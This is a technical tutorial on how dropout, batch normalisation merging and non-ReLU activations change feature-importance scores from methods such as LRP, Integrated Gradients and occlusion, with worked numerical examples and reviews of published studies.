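| Network with an operation that has no propagation rule | A first look | IG, with occlusion as a second opinion | Is the operation continuous, with useful derivatives? |
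| Two versions of a network, with and without a component | Effect of the component on explanations | IG or occlusion, with the same baseline for both | Do both versions react alike to missing inputs? |

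## Dropout at explanation time and in the trained network

Dropout is the easiest of the three components for feature-importance methods to handle, because it does nothing at inference. LRP and DeepLIFT should therefore pass each unit's score through the dropout layer unchanged. If the software has no rule for the layer and stops with an error, the user can delete the layer without changing the network's output at inference.

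Stochastic depth, a relative of dropout found in EfficientNet and many vision transformers, is nearly as simple. It applies to networks built from residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$. During training, the network skips blocks at random:

$$y = x + \frac{m}{1-p}\,F(x), \qquad m = 1 \text{ with probability } 1-p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

At inference every block runs, and the formula becomes $y = x + F(x)$. LRP has to handle this addition in any residual network. Some implementations leave out the scaling during training and multiply $F(x)$ by $1-p$ at inference instead. Gradients include this constant factor automatically, but a hand-written propagation rule has to account for it when dividing the score between $x$ and $F(x)$.

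### When dropout stays on by mistake

Explaining a network in training mode gives wrong scores. For example, a unit with weights $(2, -1)$, no bias and input $(1, 1)$ has correct Input×Gradient scores of 2 and −1. In training mode, with dropout at rate 0.5 on the inputs, each input reaches the unit as either 0 or 2, because the layer doubles the inputs it keeps. The first score is then 0 or 4 and the second is 0 or −2, so no single run gives the correct score for either input.

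For this linear unit, averaging over many runs recovers 2 and −1. With a ReLU after the sum, it no longer recovers both values. The table lists the four equally likely masks.

| Inputs kept | Sum | Output after ReLU | Scores after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4, −2 |
| First only | 4 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| Second only | −2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average of the four | 1 | 1.5 | 2, −0.5 |
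| Inference mode | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 |

When only the second input survives, the ReLU sets the negative sum to zero, so the input's negative contribution is missing from the average and its average score is half the correct size. The average output is 1.5, but the deployed unit outputs 1. The scores add up to the output in every row, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

Methods that run the network more than once can do worse, because each run draws a new dropout mask. Suppose we use occlusion to score the second input. In the original run, the mask keeps only the first input, and the network outputs 4. In the run with the second input removed, the mask drops the first input, and the network outputs 0. Occlusion then gives the second input a score of 4, when the correct score is −1.

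It is easy to leave dropout on by mistake. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, a new model is in training mode until the user calls its `eval()` method. Dropout written as a direct function call stays on even after `eval()`, unless the programmer passes it the model's current mode. A simple test is to run the same batch twice and check that the outputs match, apart from rounding. The test doesn't catch batch normalisation left in training mode, since the same batch produces the same statistics both times.

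### Random masks as error bars

Some researchers leave dropout on after training to estimate how uncertain a network is. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this procedure, called Monte Carlo dropout. Its attraction is that researchers can train the network as usual, then run the same input many times with a new random mask each time. Gal and Ghahramani gave this a Bayesian justification in 2016, in which the training data leave a range of plausible weights rather than a single best set, and the randomly masked networks serve as rough samples from that range.

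Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, applied this idea to LRP. In their ImageNet experiment, they drew 100 masks per image, computed an LRP map for each mask, and took percentiles of each pixel's scores across the maps. A pixel whose 5th percentile is positive has a positive score in about 95% of the maps. In a photograph that the classifier VGG16 labelled "castle", standard LRP gave positive scores to both the castle and a lamppost. The castle's scores were still positive at the 5th percentile, whereas the lamppost's were negative at the 5th and positive at the 95th.

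They also tested the maps by randomising the highest-scoring pixels. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 ImageNet images, the 5th-percentile map identified the most important pixels better than standard LRP did. This advantage held mainly for about the first 12% of pixels, after which the 5th-percentile map was less sensitive to moderately relevant pixels.

On the digits, the median map looked almost the same as the standard LRP map. This suggests that the distortion in the two-input example can be small in a real network, where a pixel's score passes through many units and no single mask has much effect. Leaving dropout on by accident is still a problem, because the map from a single run can fall anywhere in the spread.

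A percentile map also doesn't explain any one network. In the ReLU example, the first input's 5th percentile is 0 and the second's is −2. They add up to −2, which a ReLU can never output. Taking percentiles pixel by pixel therefore doesn't preserve completeness.

The spread estimates how much the map might vary across other plausible weights. It is not measurement error, because a deployed network in inference mode is a fixed function and a method such as Input×Gradient gives it exactly one map. The spread can't reveal a fault in the method, since a propagation rule that is wrong for GELU is wrong under every mask. It also can't show that the network relies on sensible evidence. Bykov and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark in the corner of the photographs, and the watermark scored highly even at the 5th percentile. The spread was narrow because the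 network consistently used the wrong evidence.

The dropout rate affects the spread too. For a linear unit with dropout on its inputs, the standard deviation of input $i$'s score is

$$|x_i w_i|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The first input in the example has a standard deviation of 2 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 0.67 at a rate of 0.1, with the same weights and input. Developers usually choose the rate for accuracy, so the width of the error bars partly reflects that choice. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, also reports the criticisms that Monte Carlo dropout can give wrong predictions with high confidence and that its estimates are less diverse than those from an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points.

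*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) tests whether such error bars widen when they should. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. Both remove what a network would normally learn about the task, so the uncertainty of its explanations should rise.

On a small network that predicts house prices, ensembles passed both the label test and the weight test with each of two explanation methods, LIME and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals at each ReLU). Dropout passed only the label test with LIME and only the weight test with guided backpropagation. These results contradict Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's own conclusion that dropout always passes.

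They also count dropout as passing both tests on CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weak. They compared maps using a similarity index, where 1 means identical. For IG, the uncertainty map from the network trained on random labels had a similarity of 0.894 to the map from the properly trained one, so a network that had learned nothing useful produced almost the same uncertainty map. The index also doesn't show whether uncertainty rose or fell, and in the IG example they display, randomising the weights left the uncertainty map almost blank.

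If training several networks is feasible, an ensemble gives better error bars than Monte Carlo dropout. With Monte Carlo dropout, only the dropout layers should be in training mode, because switching the whole model also changes how batch normalisation behaves. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes gradient-based methods for finding which inputs make the prediction uncertain. The resulting maps should not be read as error bars on an ordinary explanation.

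### What training with dropout changes

Dropout can also affect explanations by changing the learned weights. This matters less for large language models than it once did, because developers have often omitted dropout from pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once or a few times and is less likely to overfit. Fine-tuning code may turn dropout back on, and companies do not publish full training recipes for many of the leading models. For open-weight models, the configuration file usually gives the dropout rate.

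Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, provide some evidence on how dropout changes a network, though they scored hidden neurons over a whole dataset rather than the inputs of a single prediction. They trained fully connected networks on three small image datasets, with ReLU or sigmoid activations and several kinds of regularisation, and averaged results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. One of their scores is the mutual information between a neuron and the class:

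$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T \mid Y)$$

Here $T$ records whether the neuron's output is above a threshold, $Y$ is the class, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two equally common classes, a neuron that is active for exactly one of them scores 1 bit, while one that is active half the time regardless of class scores 0. A second score, selectivity, measures how much a neuron's behaviour on its most distinctive class differs from its overall behaviour.

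To test these scores, they set neurons to zero one after another in order of score and tracked the classification error. When they did this across all layers at once, informative neurons appeared unimportant. Removing the neurons with the least mutual information raised the error more than removing random ones, and the effect was severe in networks trained with dropout. This happened because first-layer neurons detect general features and score low individually, so the procedure removed the first layer, which all later layers depend on.

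Within a single layer, high-scoring neurons generally mattered more in ReLU networks trained with dropout, with weight decay or with no regularisation. The link between score and importance was very weak in sigmoid networks, and unclear in networks trained with both dropout and batch normalisation, whatever the activation function. Networks trained with both withstood random removals better, but removing neurons by score made little difference. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the combination makes deeper neurons more redundant. They did not train networks with batch normalisation alone, so the result doesn't isolate its effect.

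They also found that in ReLU networks trained with dropout on the two simpler datasets, setting a neuron to zero did less damage than setting it to its average value, especially in the second layer. The results were mixed for networks trained with weight decay instead. Dropout probably made the difference by exposing the networks to zeroed neurons during training. In removal tests, zero is therefore not an equally neutral replacement for every network.

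Dropout can also select neurons by importance. *Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) scores neurons with a backward method during training and drops the high-scoring ones more often. It always drops a neuron that holds the entire score and keeps any neuron with no score. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy to 81.94%, against 80.03% for the next-best dropout variant tested, and the networks relied on more of their neurons. A flatter importance map from such a network would reflect its training rather than a defect in the importance method. The backward method assumes non-negative activations, as the z⁺ rule does, so the training procedure does not automatically carry over to GELU or SiLU.

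### Dropping input features during training

Dropping input features during training, rather than hidden units, prepares the model for the missing inputs that occlusion creates, and so reduces missingness bias.

Yi, Grøvik and colleagues (2019) used this form of dropout in *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation*. Their network finds tumours from four kinds of MRI scan of the same brain. During training, they blanked out each kind with probability 25%, always leaving at least one, and scaled up the rest to compensate. When the scan called BRAVO was removed at test time, the detection score (out of 100) fell from 45 to 37 for this network and from 46 to 0 for one trained without the dropout. A network trained without BRAVO scored 40.

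Judged by removal, BRAVO therefore accounts for all 46 points of the ordinary network's performance, although a network trained without BRAVO scored only 6 points lower. Most of the 46-point loss must come from the ordinary network's inability to handle a blank channel. Removing BRAVO from the dropout-trained network lowered performance by 8 points, much closer to the 6-point loss from training without it. Removing the other three scans one at a time lowered the dropout-trained network's performance by 7, 3 and 1 points.

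In the same study, Yi and colleagues measured "saliency" with and without dropout by adding up the absolute gradient of the training error with respect to each kind of scan over the course of training. They did not compare heatmaps of finished models. The pattern varied across four runs without dropout. In all four runs with dropout, three kinds of scan accumulated gradient at about the same rate, and the fourth, FLAIR, accumulated it most slowly. This suggests that dropout made training more consistent, though the number of runs was small. A scan's accumulated gradient did not always match the effect of removing it. For example, removing one of the three scans with similar gradients lowered performance by only 3 points, probably because BRAVO contains much of the same information.

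Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, used the technique on a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) that detects attacks in internet traffic. During training, they set each of the $n$ features to zero with probability $1/n$, so on average one was missing. They also gave the network an extra input per feature to mark whether it was missing, since zero can be a genuine value. They compared this with a common approach that replaces a feature with values drawn at random from the dataset.

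| Feature | Accuracy lost with random replacement | Accuracy lost after training with dropped features |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 20.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Packet length | 16.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Destination port | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Source port | 6.0 points | 0.3 points |

The protocol went from first place to almost no importance because the network can infer it from other features, such as the RST flag, which occurs in only one of the protocols. Removing the protocol and the flag together lowered accuracy by 8.5 times the sum of the two separate losses. Hartl and colleagues conclude that random replacement vastly overestimates importance. That is true if importance means how much unique information a feature carries. But a network trained normally may still rely heavily on the protocol field, and someone who wants to know what happens if that field is corrupted needs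 the larger estimate from random replacement.

Training with dropped features reduced accuracy on whole connections from 99.65% to 99.43%, and Hartl and colleagues recommend training two models, a regular one for use and a second one for measuring importance. The importance scores then describe a different network from the one in use. In most of Yi and colleagues' designs, blanking out scans barely reduced performance, so one network could serve both purposes.

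Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, warn against replacing a feature with its average without retraining, a procedure they confusingly also call dropout. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ on a feature of variance 1, the replacement raises the squared error by $\beta^2$. If the feature has correlation ρ with one other feature and none with the rest, a retrained model can partly make up for the loss, and the error rises by only

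$$\beta^2(1-\rho^2)$$

With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, these come to 2.25 and 0.43. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that forecasts winter rain in the south-western United States from ocean temperatures. Several of its inputs measure nearly the same stretch of the Pacific. Replacing these inputs with averages greatly overstated the importance of two of them compared with retraining.

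They want to measure how important a feature is for predicting the outcome, and they accept that replacement without retraining works better for finding out what affects a given model. In the linear example, 2.25 correctly describes how much the model relies on the feature. Even that reading is less reliable in a nonlinear network, because setting one of two closely related inputs to its average can create a combination that never occurred in training.

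Retraining once per feature is slow, so Gao and colleagues instead approximate the trained network as a linear function of its weights and solve for the small correction that best makes up for the missing feature. In a simulation with four features, this took 0.6 seconds, compared with 7.5 for retraining, and was about as accurate. A hospital deciding whether to stop taking one kind of scan needs this sort of estimate, or full retraining. To find out what its current network will do when that scan is missing, the hospital should remove the scan from the network's input and measure the result.

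## Merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers

At inference, batch normalisation only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another, but this is enough to make LRP assign relevance to the wrong input.

Take a unit with inputs $x = (1, 1)$, weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, followed by a batch-normalisation layer with mean 0, variance 1, scale −1 and shift 3. The weighted sum is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the normalisation layer turns it into $-1 \times 1 + 3 = 2$. Written as a single step, the two layers compute

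$$-2x_1 + x_2 + 3$$

so $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 and $x_2$ raises it by 1. Merging replaces the two layers with this one, which has weights $(-2, 1)$ and bias 3. The function is the same, but LRP's scores depend on whether the user merges the layers, applies a rule to each, or skips the normalisation layer by passing its score through unchanged.

| Treatment | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
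|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, then z⁺ rule | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Skip the normalisation, then z⁺ rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z⁺ rule on both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-rule on the normalisation, z⁺ rule on the weighted sum | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Skip the normalisation, then ε-rule | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| ε-rule on both layers, or merge, then ε-rule | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient, IG from zero, occlusion with zeros | −2 | 1 | −1 |

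Skipping the layer is correct for dropout, but here it gives the whole score to $x_1$, the input that lowers the output, because the z⁺ rule uses only positive weights and is applied to the weights before the negative scale reverses their signs. With the ε-rule, skipping gives both scores the wrong sign and doubles their size. In both cases, the scores still add up to the output of 2.

Applying the z⁺ rule to each layer fails for a different reason. The rule discards negative weights at every layer, so it drops both the weight of $x_2$ and the scale, even though their product is positive. In the example, the normalisation layer's only weight is −1, so there are no positive contributions to divide the score among, and none of it reaches the inputs. The ε-rule keeps negative contributions and gives the same scores before and after merging.

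Skipping a normalisation layer distorts the scores less when its scale is positive. If the layer follows a weighted sum, it multiplies all of a unit's weights by the same positive number, which cancels from the z⁺ fraction. Skipping the layer then gives the same scores as merging it, provided the rule leaves biases out of the fraction. However, ordinary training does not keep the scale positive.

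*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes LRP as implementation invariant only for standard rules on specific families of architecture. The z⁺ rule is standard and a convolution followed by batch normalisation is very common, but that doesn't guarantee that a user's network belongs to one of those families.

### The shift is a hidden bias

In the example, the ε-rule's scores add up to −1, but the output is 2. The difference of 3 is the normalisation layer's shift, which does not come from any input.

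Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show where the missing amount goes. In any ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

where the second sum runs over all the biases. These include the constants that arise from the means stored in batch-normalisation layers, which Srinivas and Fleuret often found to be much larger than the explicit biases. For the small unit, the formula gives $2 = -1 + 3$.

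Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to test how much they depend on these constants. This destroyed the accuracy of most of the modern ones, and every network that was sensitive to the change used batch normalisation. Of the six networks without batch normalisation, only one lost more than 1% of its performance.

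She also added up activation times gradient at each layer of ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle. The network's output was 18.3, but the layer totals differed greatly from it and many were negative. She then gradually removed the biases while retraining the network, which recovered over 99% of its performance. Each layer's total then equalled the new output, 20.2.

Merging moves the hidden bias into the weighted sum, where the propagation rule still has to handle it. If the z⁺ rule leaves out the bias, $x_2$ receives the full score of 2 even though it contributed only 1. If the rule includes the bias as another positive contribution, $x_2$ receives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{1+3} = 0.5$ and the bias receives 1.5.

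Srinivas and Fleuret propose displaying the biases' share. A convolution adds its bias at every position in the image, and the gradient at each position shows how much the bias mattered there, so the shares form a map that can be added to the pixel scores. Grabska-Barwińska disputes the benefit. She got better maps from hidden-layer activations than from biases. Removing the biases from ResNet-50 made its signed maps more accurate but didn't improve the best unsigned importance maps, and she concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

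This seems reasonable for someone who only wants to see where the evidence is. But anyone dividing a risk score among its causes can't leave a large part of it unassigned. Methods that explain a difference from a baseline avoid the problem, because the constant appears in both outputs and cancels. The small unit outputs 3 at a baseline of zero, so the change to explain is −1, which equals the sum of IG's scores.

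### In training mode, the scores depend on the other examples

In training mode, batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the batch holds two examples, ours with a weighted sum of 1 and another with a sum of 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so our example's sum becomes −1 after standardisation, and the unit outputs 4. If the other example's sum is −1 instead, the mean is 0 and the unit outputs 2, even though our example hasn't changed.

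The gradient is wrong in both batches as well. Changing one input now also changes the mean and the standard deviation. If $z$ is our example's sum, $\hat z$ its standardised value, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of values that the layer averages over, then (ignoring the small constant δ)

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n} - \frac{\hat z^2}{n}\right)$$

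In a batch of two, $\hat z$ is always 1 or −1, so the derivative is zero and Input×Gradient gives both inputs a score of zero. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, and is often much smaller in a convolutional layer, where $n$ counts every position in every image. *¶ILCRO* (Moens, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi, 2020) draws the same distinction between training and test time in its analysis of which pixels affect a convolutional network most. At test time, batch normalisation only multiplies the result by a constant, but during training the derivatives depend on the activations.

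Some explanation methods build their own batches, which makes this mistake easy to overlook. Software often runs all the steps of IG's path, or all the occluded copies of an image, as one batch. In training mode, each step or copy then affects the outputs of the others. PyTorch also updates the stored mean and variance on every forward pass in training mode, so producing the explanation changes the model.

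The user can detect the problem by running an example alone and then together with other examples. In inference mode, the example's two outputs match, apart from rounding.

### Formulas for three layer orders

The merging formulas are easier to read with the layer's scale and standard deviation combined into one number $s$:

$$y = s(x - \mu) + \beta, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}$$

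In VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, normalisation directly follows the convolution. The merged layer multiplies all the weights leading into unit $j$ by that unit's scale:

$$w'_{ij} = s_j w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = s_j(b_j - \mu_j) + \beta_j$$

When normalisation comes before the linear layer, each input $i$ has its own scale, and the shifts of all the inputs accumulate in the new bias:

$$w'_{ij} = s_i w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}(\beta_i - s_i\mu_i)$$

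When batch normalisation comes before the neighbouring layer, skipping it includes the effect of each shift in the corresponding input's score. For example, an input of zero with a shift of 3 enters the next layer as 3 and may receive a large score because of the shift.

DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the convolution. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, handle this by swapping the ReLU and the normalisation. The ReLU then needs a new threshold $t$, the value that normalisation maps to zero:

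$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s(x-\mu)+\beta\big) = s\big(T(x)-\mu\big)+\beta, \qquad t = \mu - \frac{\beta}{s}$$

$$T(x) = \max(x, t) \text{ if } s > 0, \qquad T(x) = \min(x, t) \text{ if } s < 0$$

After the swap, the normalisation comes directly before the convolution, so the second pair of formulas can merge the two. With the example's scale of −1 and shift of 3, the threshold is 3. A sum of 1 is below the threshold, so it passes unchanged and normalisation turns it into 2. A sum of 4 is capped at 3, which normalisation turns into 0, the same output the original ReLU gave.

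The published version of this formula has a sign error. For negative scales, it keeps $x$ when $x < -t$ rather than when $x < t$. In the example, 1 is not below −3, so the published formula replaces it with 3, and the unit outputs 0 instead of 2. A scale of zero needs separate treatment because $t$ is then undefined and the layer outputs a constant.

Swapping the two operations preserves the network's function but can give inactive units nonzero scores. Suppose that $s = 1$, $\mu = 0$, $\beta = -2$ and $x = 1$. Normalisation gives −1 and the ReLU gives 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. After the swap, the threshold is 2 and $T(1) = 2$. With a weight of 1, the unit now contributes 2 to the next layer, and the merged bias of −2 cancels it. If another unit contributes 3, the output is 3 in both versions. The ε-rule gives the two units scores of 0 and 3 before the swap, and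 2 and 3 after it. LRP normally passes scores through an activation function unchanged, so the inactive unit's score of 2 continues down to the inputs. Setting the scores of inactive units to zero can prevent this.

When batch normalisation comes before a padded convolution, a single merged bias gives wrong outputs at the image's borders. The network adds a border of zeros after normalising the image, so the shift applies inside the image but not in the border. Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a normalisation layer that only adds 1, followed by a filter that sums each 2×2 block of pixels. In the middle of the image, the filter sums four of the added ones, so the merged bias should be 4. At an edge it sums two, and at a corner only one. If the top-left pixel is 1, the correct corner output is 2, but a merged bias of 4 gives 5. Pahde and colleagues solve this with a bias that varies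 by position, which they compute by passing a constant image of the shifts through the padded filter. Standard convolutional layers accept only one bias per filter, so this needs custom code.

Some networks also join several sources of data before the linear layer. The Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures, joins the features of two image positions, their coordinates and an encoding of the question into a vector of 180 numbers. Only the 48 image features went through batch normalisation, so only their weights should change.

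### Why gradients give the same scores after merging

Merging doesn't change the output for any input, so it doesn't change the derivatives with respect to the input. Input×Gradient, IG, occlusion and LIME therefore give the same scores before and after merging. In the example, the chain rule multiplies the weight of 2 by the scale of −1, and the merged layer's weight is the product, −2.

DeepLIFT's rescale rule also gives the same scores in all three layer orders, as long as the software treats normalisation as a linear layer. The shift cancels out of every difference between input and reference, and the scale multiplies the ratio as it does a gradient.

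Grad-CAM needs more care, because it uses the activations of a chosen layer. In the original unit, the linear layer outputs 1 and the gradient with respect to it is −1. Their product is negative, so Grad-CAM sets it to zero. The merged linear layer outputs 2 with a gradient of 1, so the map shows 2. Engineers often merge batch normalisation to speed up a deployed model, and a Grad-CAM script that refers to "the last convolution" will then compute its map from a different quantity. Reading the feature map after the ReLU avoids this, except in the DenseNet order, where merging also changes the ReLU's output.

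### From skipping the layer to rewriting the network

LRP had difficulties with normalisation before it was used with batch normalisation. In 2016, Alexander Binder and colleagues extended LRP to local renormalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity computed from neighbouring activations. Because the divisor changes with the input, fixed weights cannot replace such a layer. Layer normalisation in transformers has the same problem.

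Batch normalisation looked simpler, and some researchers skipped it. By 2019, tests on widely used networks had shown that several intuitive published rules performed poorly on it, which led to a new LRP rule for the layer. In the same work, applying the ε-rule to batch normalisation exposed training artefacts in MobileNet and design artefacts in ResNet. An observation from the LRP analysis also led to a change to ResNet that made it converge faster early in training.

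Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, merged batch normalisation layers into neighbouring linear layers instead of writing a separate rule for them. They derived formulas for normalisation before and after a linear layer, and compared merging with skipping on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For hidden layers, they used the z⁺ rule, with positive biases counted in the fraction.

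On the digits, merging made little difference to a convolutional network's maps, apart from slightly less colour inside the loops of a 0 or a 9. The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation. Skipping the batch normalisation layers worked about as well as merging them when the object stood out against a plain background, but merging gave much clearer maps for a frog, a horse and a deer in cluttered scenes. Positive scales cancel from the z⁺ rule in this layer order, so the improvement would have to come from negative scales or the biases.

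Guillemot and colleagues judged the maps by eye, expecting a good one to colour the object and leave the background white. This assumes that the network uses the object, but a faithful map may show that it doesn't. For their fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the maps highlighted all the pixels in the centre of the image, whether they merged the batch normalisation layers or skipped them. Yet one of these networks had the best accuracy of the three fully connected ones, 98.3%. They guess that the maps look this way because digits always appear in the same place.

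Later work generalised the approach under the name canonisation. Because rule-based methods depend on a network's layout, *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) restructures the network into an equivalent one that the established rules fit.

### Measured effects of merging

Pahde and colleagues extended canonisation to EfficientNet and DenseNet and measured its effect on explanations. They used pre-trained classifiers and up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each network, they computed explanations before and after merging, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

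The study used Excitation Backprop, LRP-α2β1 and LRP-ε+. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to the z⁺ rule when activations are non-negative. In the convolutional layers, LRP-α2β1 gives the positive contributions to a unit twice the unit's score and the negative contributions minus one times that score, while LRP-ε+ uses a z⁺-type rule. Both LRP variants use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers.

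The table shows faithfulness before and after merging. Faithfulness here is the fall in the output, averaged over all the steps, as image regions are blurred one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. Higher values are better.

| Network | Excitation Backprop | LRP-α2β1 | LRP-ε+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
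| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Merging raised faithfulness in eight of the twelve comparisons, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one. Pahde and colleagues give averages without error bars, so a rise of 0.01 means little, but the changes on DenseNet are too large to dismiss. For Excitation Backprop on that network, the share of the score inside the box around the object also rose, from 53% to 73%, and the maps became much less sensitive to small changes in the image.

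Depth may be part of the reason. Pahde and colleagues found that merging raised Excitation Backprop's faithfulness from 0.05 to 0.30 on the larger DenseNet-161 and from 0.24 to 0.36 on ResNet-50, but did not change it on ResNet-18. In both families, the deeper network scored lower before merging but not much lower afterwards. We would expect this if each unmerged layer adds a little error, though two pairs of networks are not much evidence. Merging did not change the scores of the two LRP variants on ResNet-50, so the rule matters as well.

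The drop on EfficientNet-B0 also occurred on two other image datasets, for which Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the network. The faithfulness of LRP-α2β1 fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on Pascal VOC and from 0.21 to 0.11 on MS COCO. They conclude that α2β1 is a poor choice for EfficientNets, but that can't fully explain the drop, because α2β1 had the highest faithfulness of the three on ImageNet before merging. EfficientNet also contains gates and SiLU activations, which can be negative. Either could interact badly with α2β1 once the layers are merged, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

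Merging stops the importance scores from depending on whether the engineer wrote one linear map as one layer or two, but it doesn't make the propagation rule suitable for the rest of the network. Merging can also lower the measured score if a second error happened to be offsetting the one it removes. I would still merge first and choose the rule afterwards. On EfficientNet-B0, merging with LRP-ε+ gives 0.30, slightly better than unmerged α2β1, and the result no longer depends on how the engineer wrote the normalisation.

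How much merging improves the scores also depends on how they were computed before merging. For the LRP variants, Pahde and colleagues list rules for convolutional and fully connected layers but none for batch normalisation, so the unmerged scores depend on how the software handles a layer without a rule. Another program might skip the layer or apply the ε-rule to it, which would change how much merging helps.

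Merging sometimes worsened other measures of quality. On DenseNet-121, it made Excitation Backprop's maps for different classes more alike, which is a fault under the usual test. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps concentrating on the object regardless of class. They also tested a Relation Network on artificial scenes where the objects needed for each answer are known. For simple questions, merging reduced the share of Excitation Backprop's score that fell on the right object from 76% to 70%, but raised it from 75% to 83% for an LRP variant adapted to the network.

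Merging can also change which settings of a rule work best. Pahde and colleagues tried six values of γ in each of four groups of layers in a VGG-13 network, with and without merging, 2,592 combinations in all. The early-layer γ that gave the most faithful maps depended heavily on whether they had merged the network. Settings tuned on an unmerged network should therefore be tuned again after merging.

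More recent methods tend to handle batch normalisation in other ways rather than test whether merging helps. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which separates the contributions of different sensors, keeps batch normalisation in inference mode and splits off its bias. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that software records for computing gradients, so it needs no separate rule for each named layer. Scores can still depend on the layout after a layer is broken into smaller steps, as the two-layer case with the z⁺ rule showed.

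### Software for merging, and how to check it

Zennit, the LRP library for PyTorch that Pahde and colleagues used, can merge batch normalisation and restore the original network afterwards. Its `SequentialMergeBatchNorm` class automatically searches for normalisation directly after a linear layer, which is convenient for VGG and ResNet but doesn't cover normalisation that comes before the linear layer. With `NamedMergeBatchNorm`, the user lists which layers to merge.

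The automatic search follows the order in which the programmer registered the layers, which may differ from the order in which the network runs them. It also can't detect an activation function written as a direct function call. Suppose a convolution outputs −1, a ReLU written as a function call turns this into 0, and a normalisation layer adds 3, giving a correct output of 3. If the software misses the ReLU and merges the shift into the convolution, the convolution outputs 2, which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

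Comparing the network's outputs before and after merging catches this error, as well as a wrong threshold or a wrong bias at the border. The network should be in inference mode, and the outputs should match to within rounding error on a varied set of real inputs. Comparing activations just after the merged layers also helps, because a small error at the border of an early layer may barely affect the final output.

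Matching outputs show only that the merged network computes the same function. To check the propagation rule as well, the user can build the small unit with scale −1 and shift 3. After merging, the z⁺ rule should give scores of 0 and 2 if it ignores biases, or 0 and 0.5 if it counts them. A score of 2 for $x_1$ means the software skipped the normalisation layer.

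## Replacing ReLU with other activation functions

Merging works for batch normalisation because the layer is linear at inference. An activation function is not linear, so no neighbouring layer can absorb it, and a feature-importance method has to deal with it directly. Several methods do this correctly only for ReLU, because they rely on a property that its smooth replacements lack:

$$g(z) = z\,g'(z)$$

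Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, also has the property. Any function that has it must be a straight line on each side of zero, which rules out softplus, GELU and SiLU.

Because of this property, Input×Gradient scores sum exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases. In each linear layer, a unit's inputs times their weights add up to $z$, and the ReLU outputs $z$ times its slope at $z$. The sum of activation times gradient is therefore the same at every layer. The ε-rule's agreement with Input×Gradient depends on the same property, and so does Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for the biases' share of the output.

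### What goes wrong with SiLU

For SiLU, $g(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, the product of input and slope contains an extra term:

$$z\,g'(z) = g(z) + z^2\,\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

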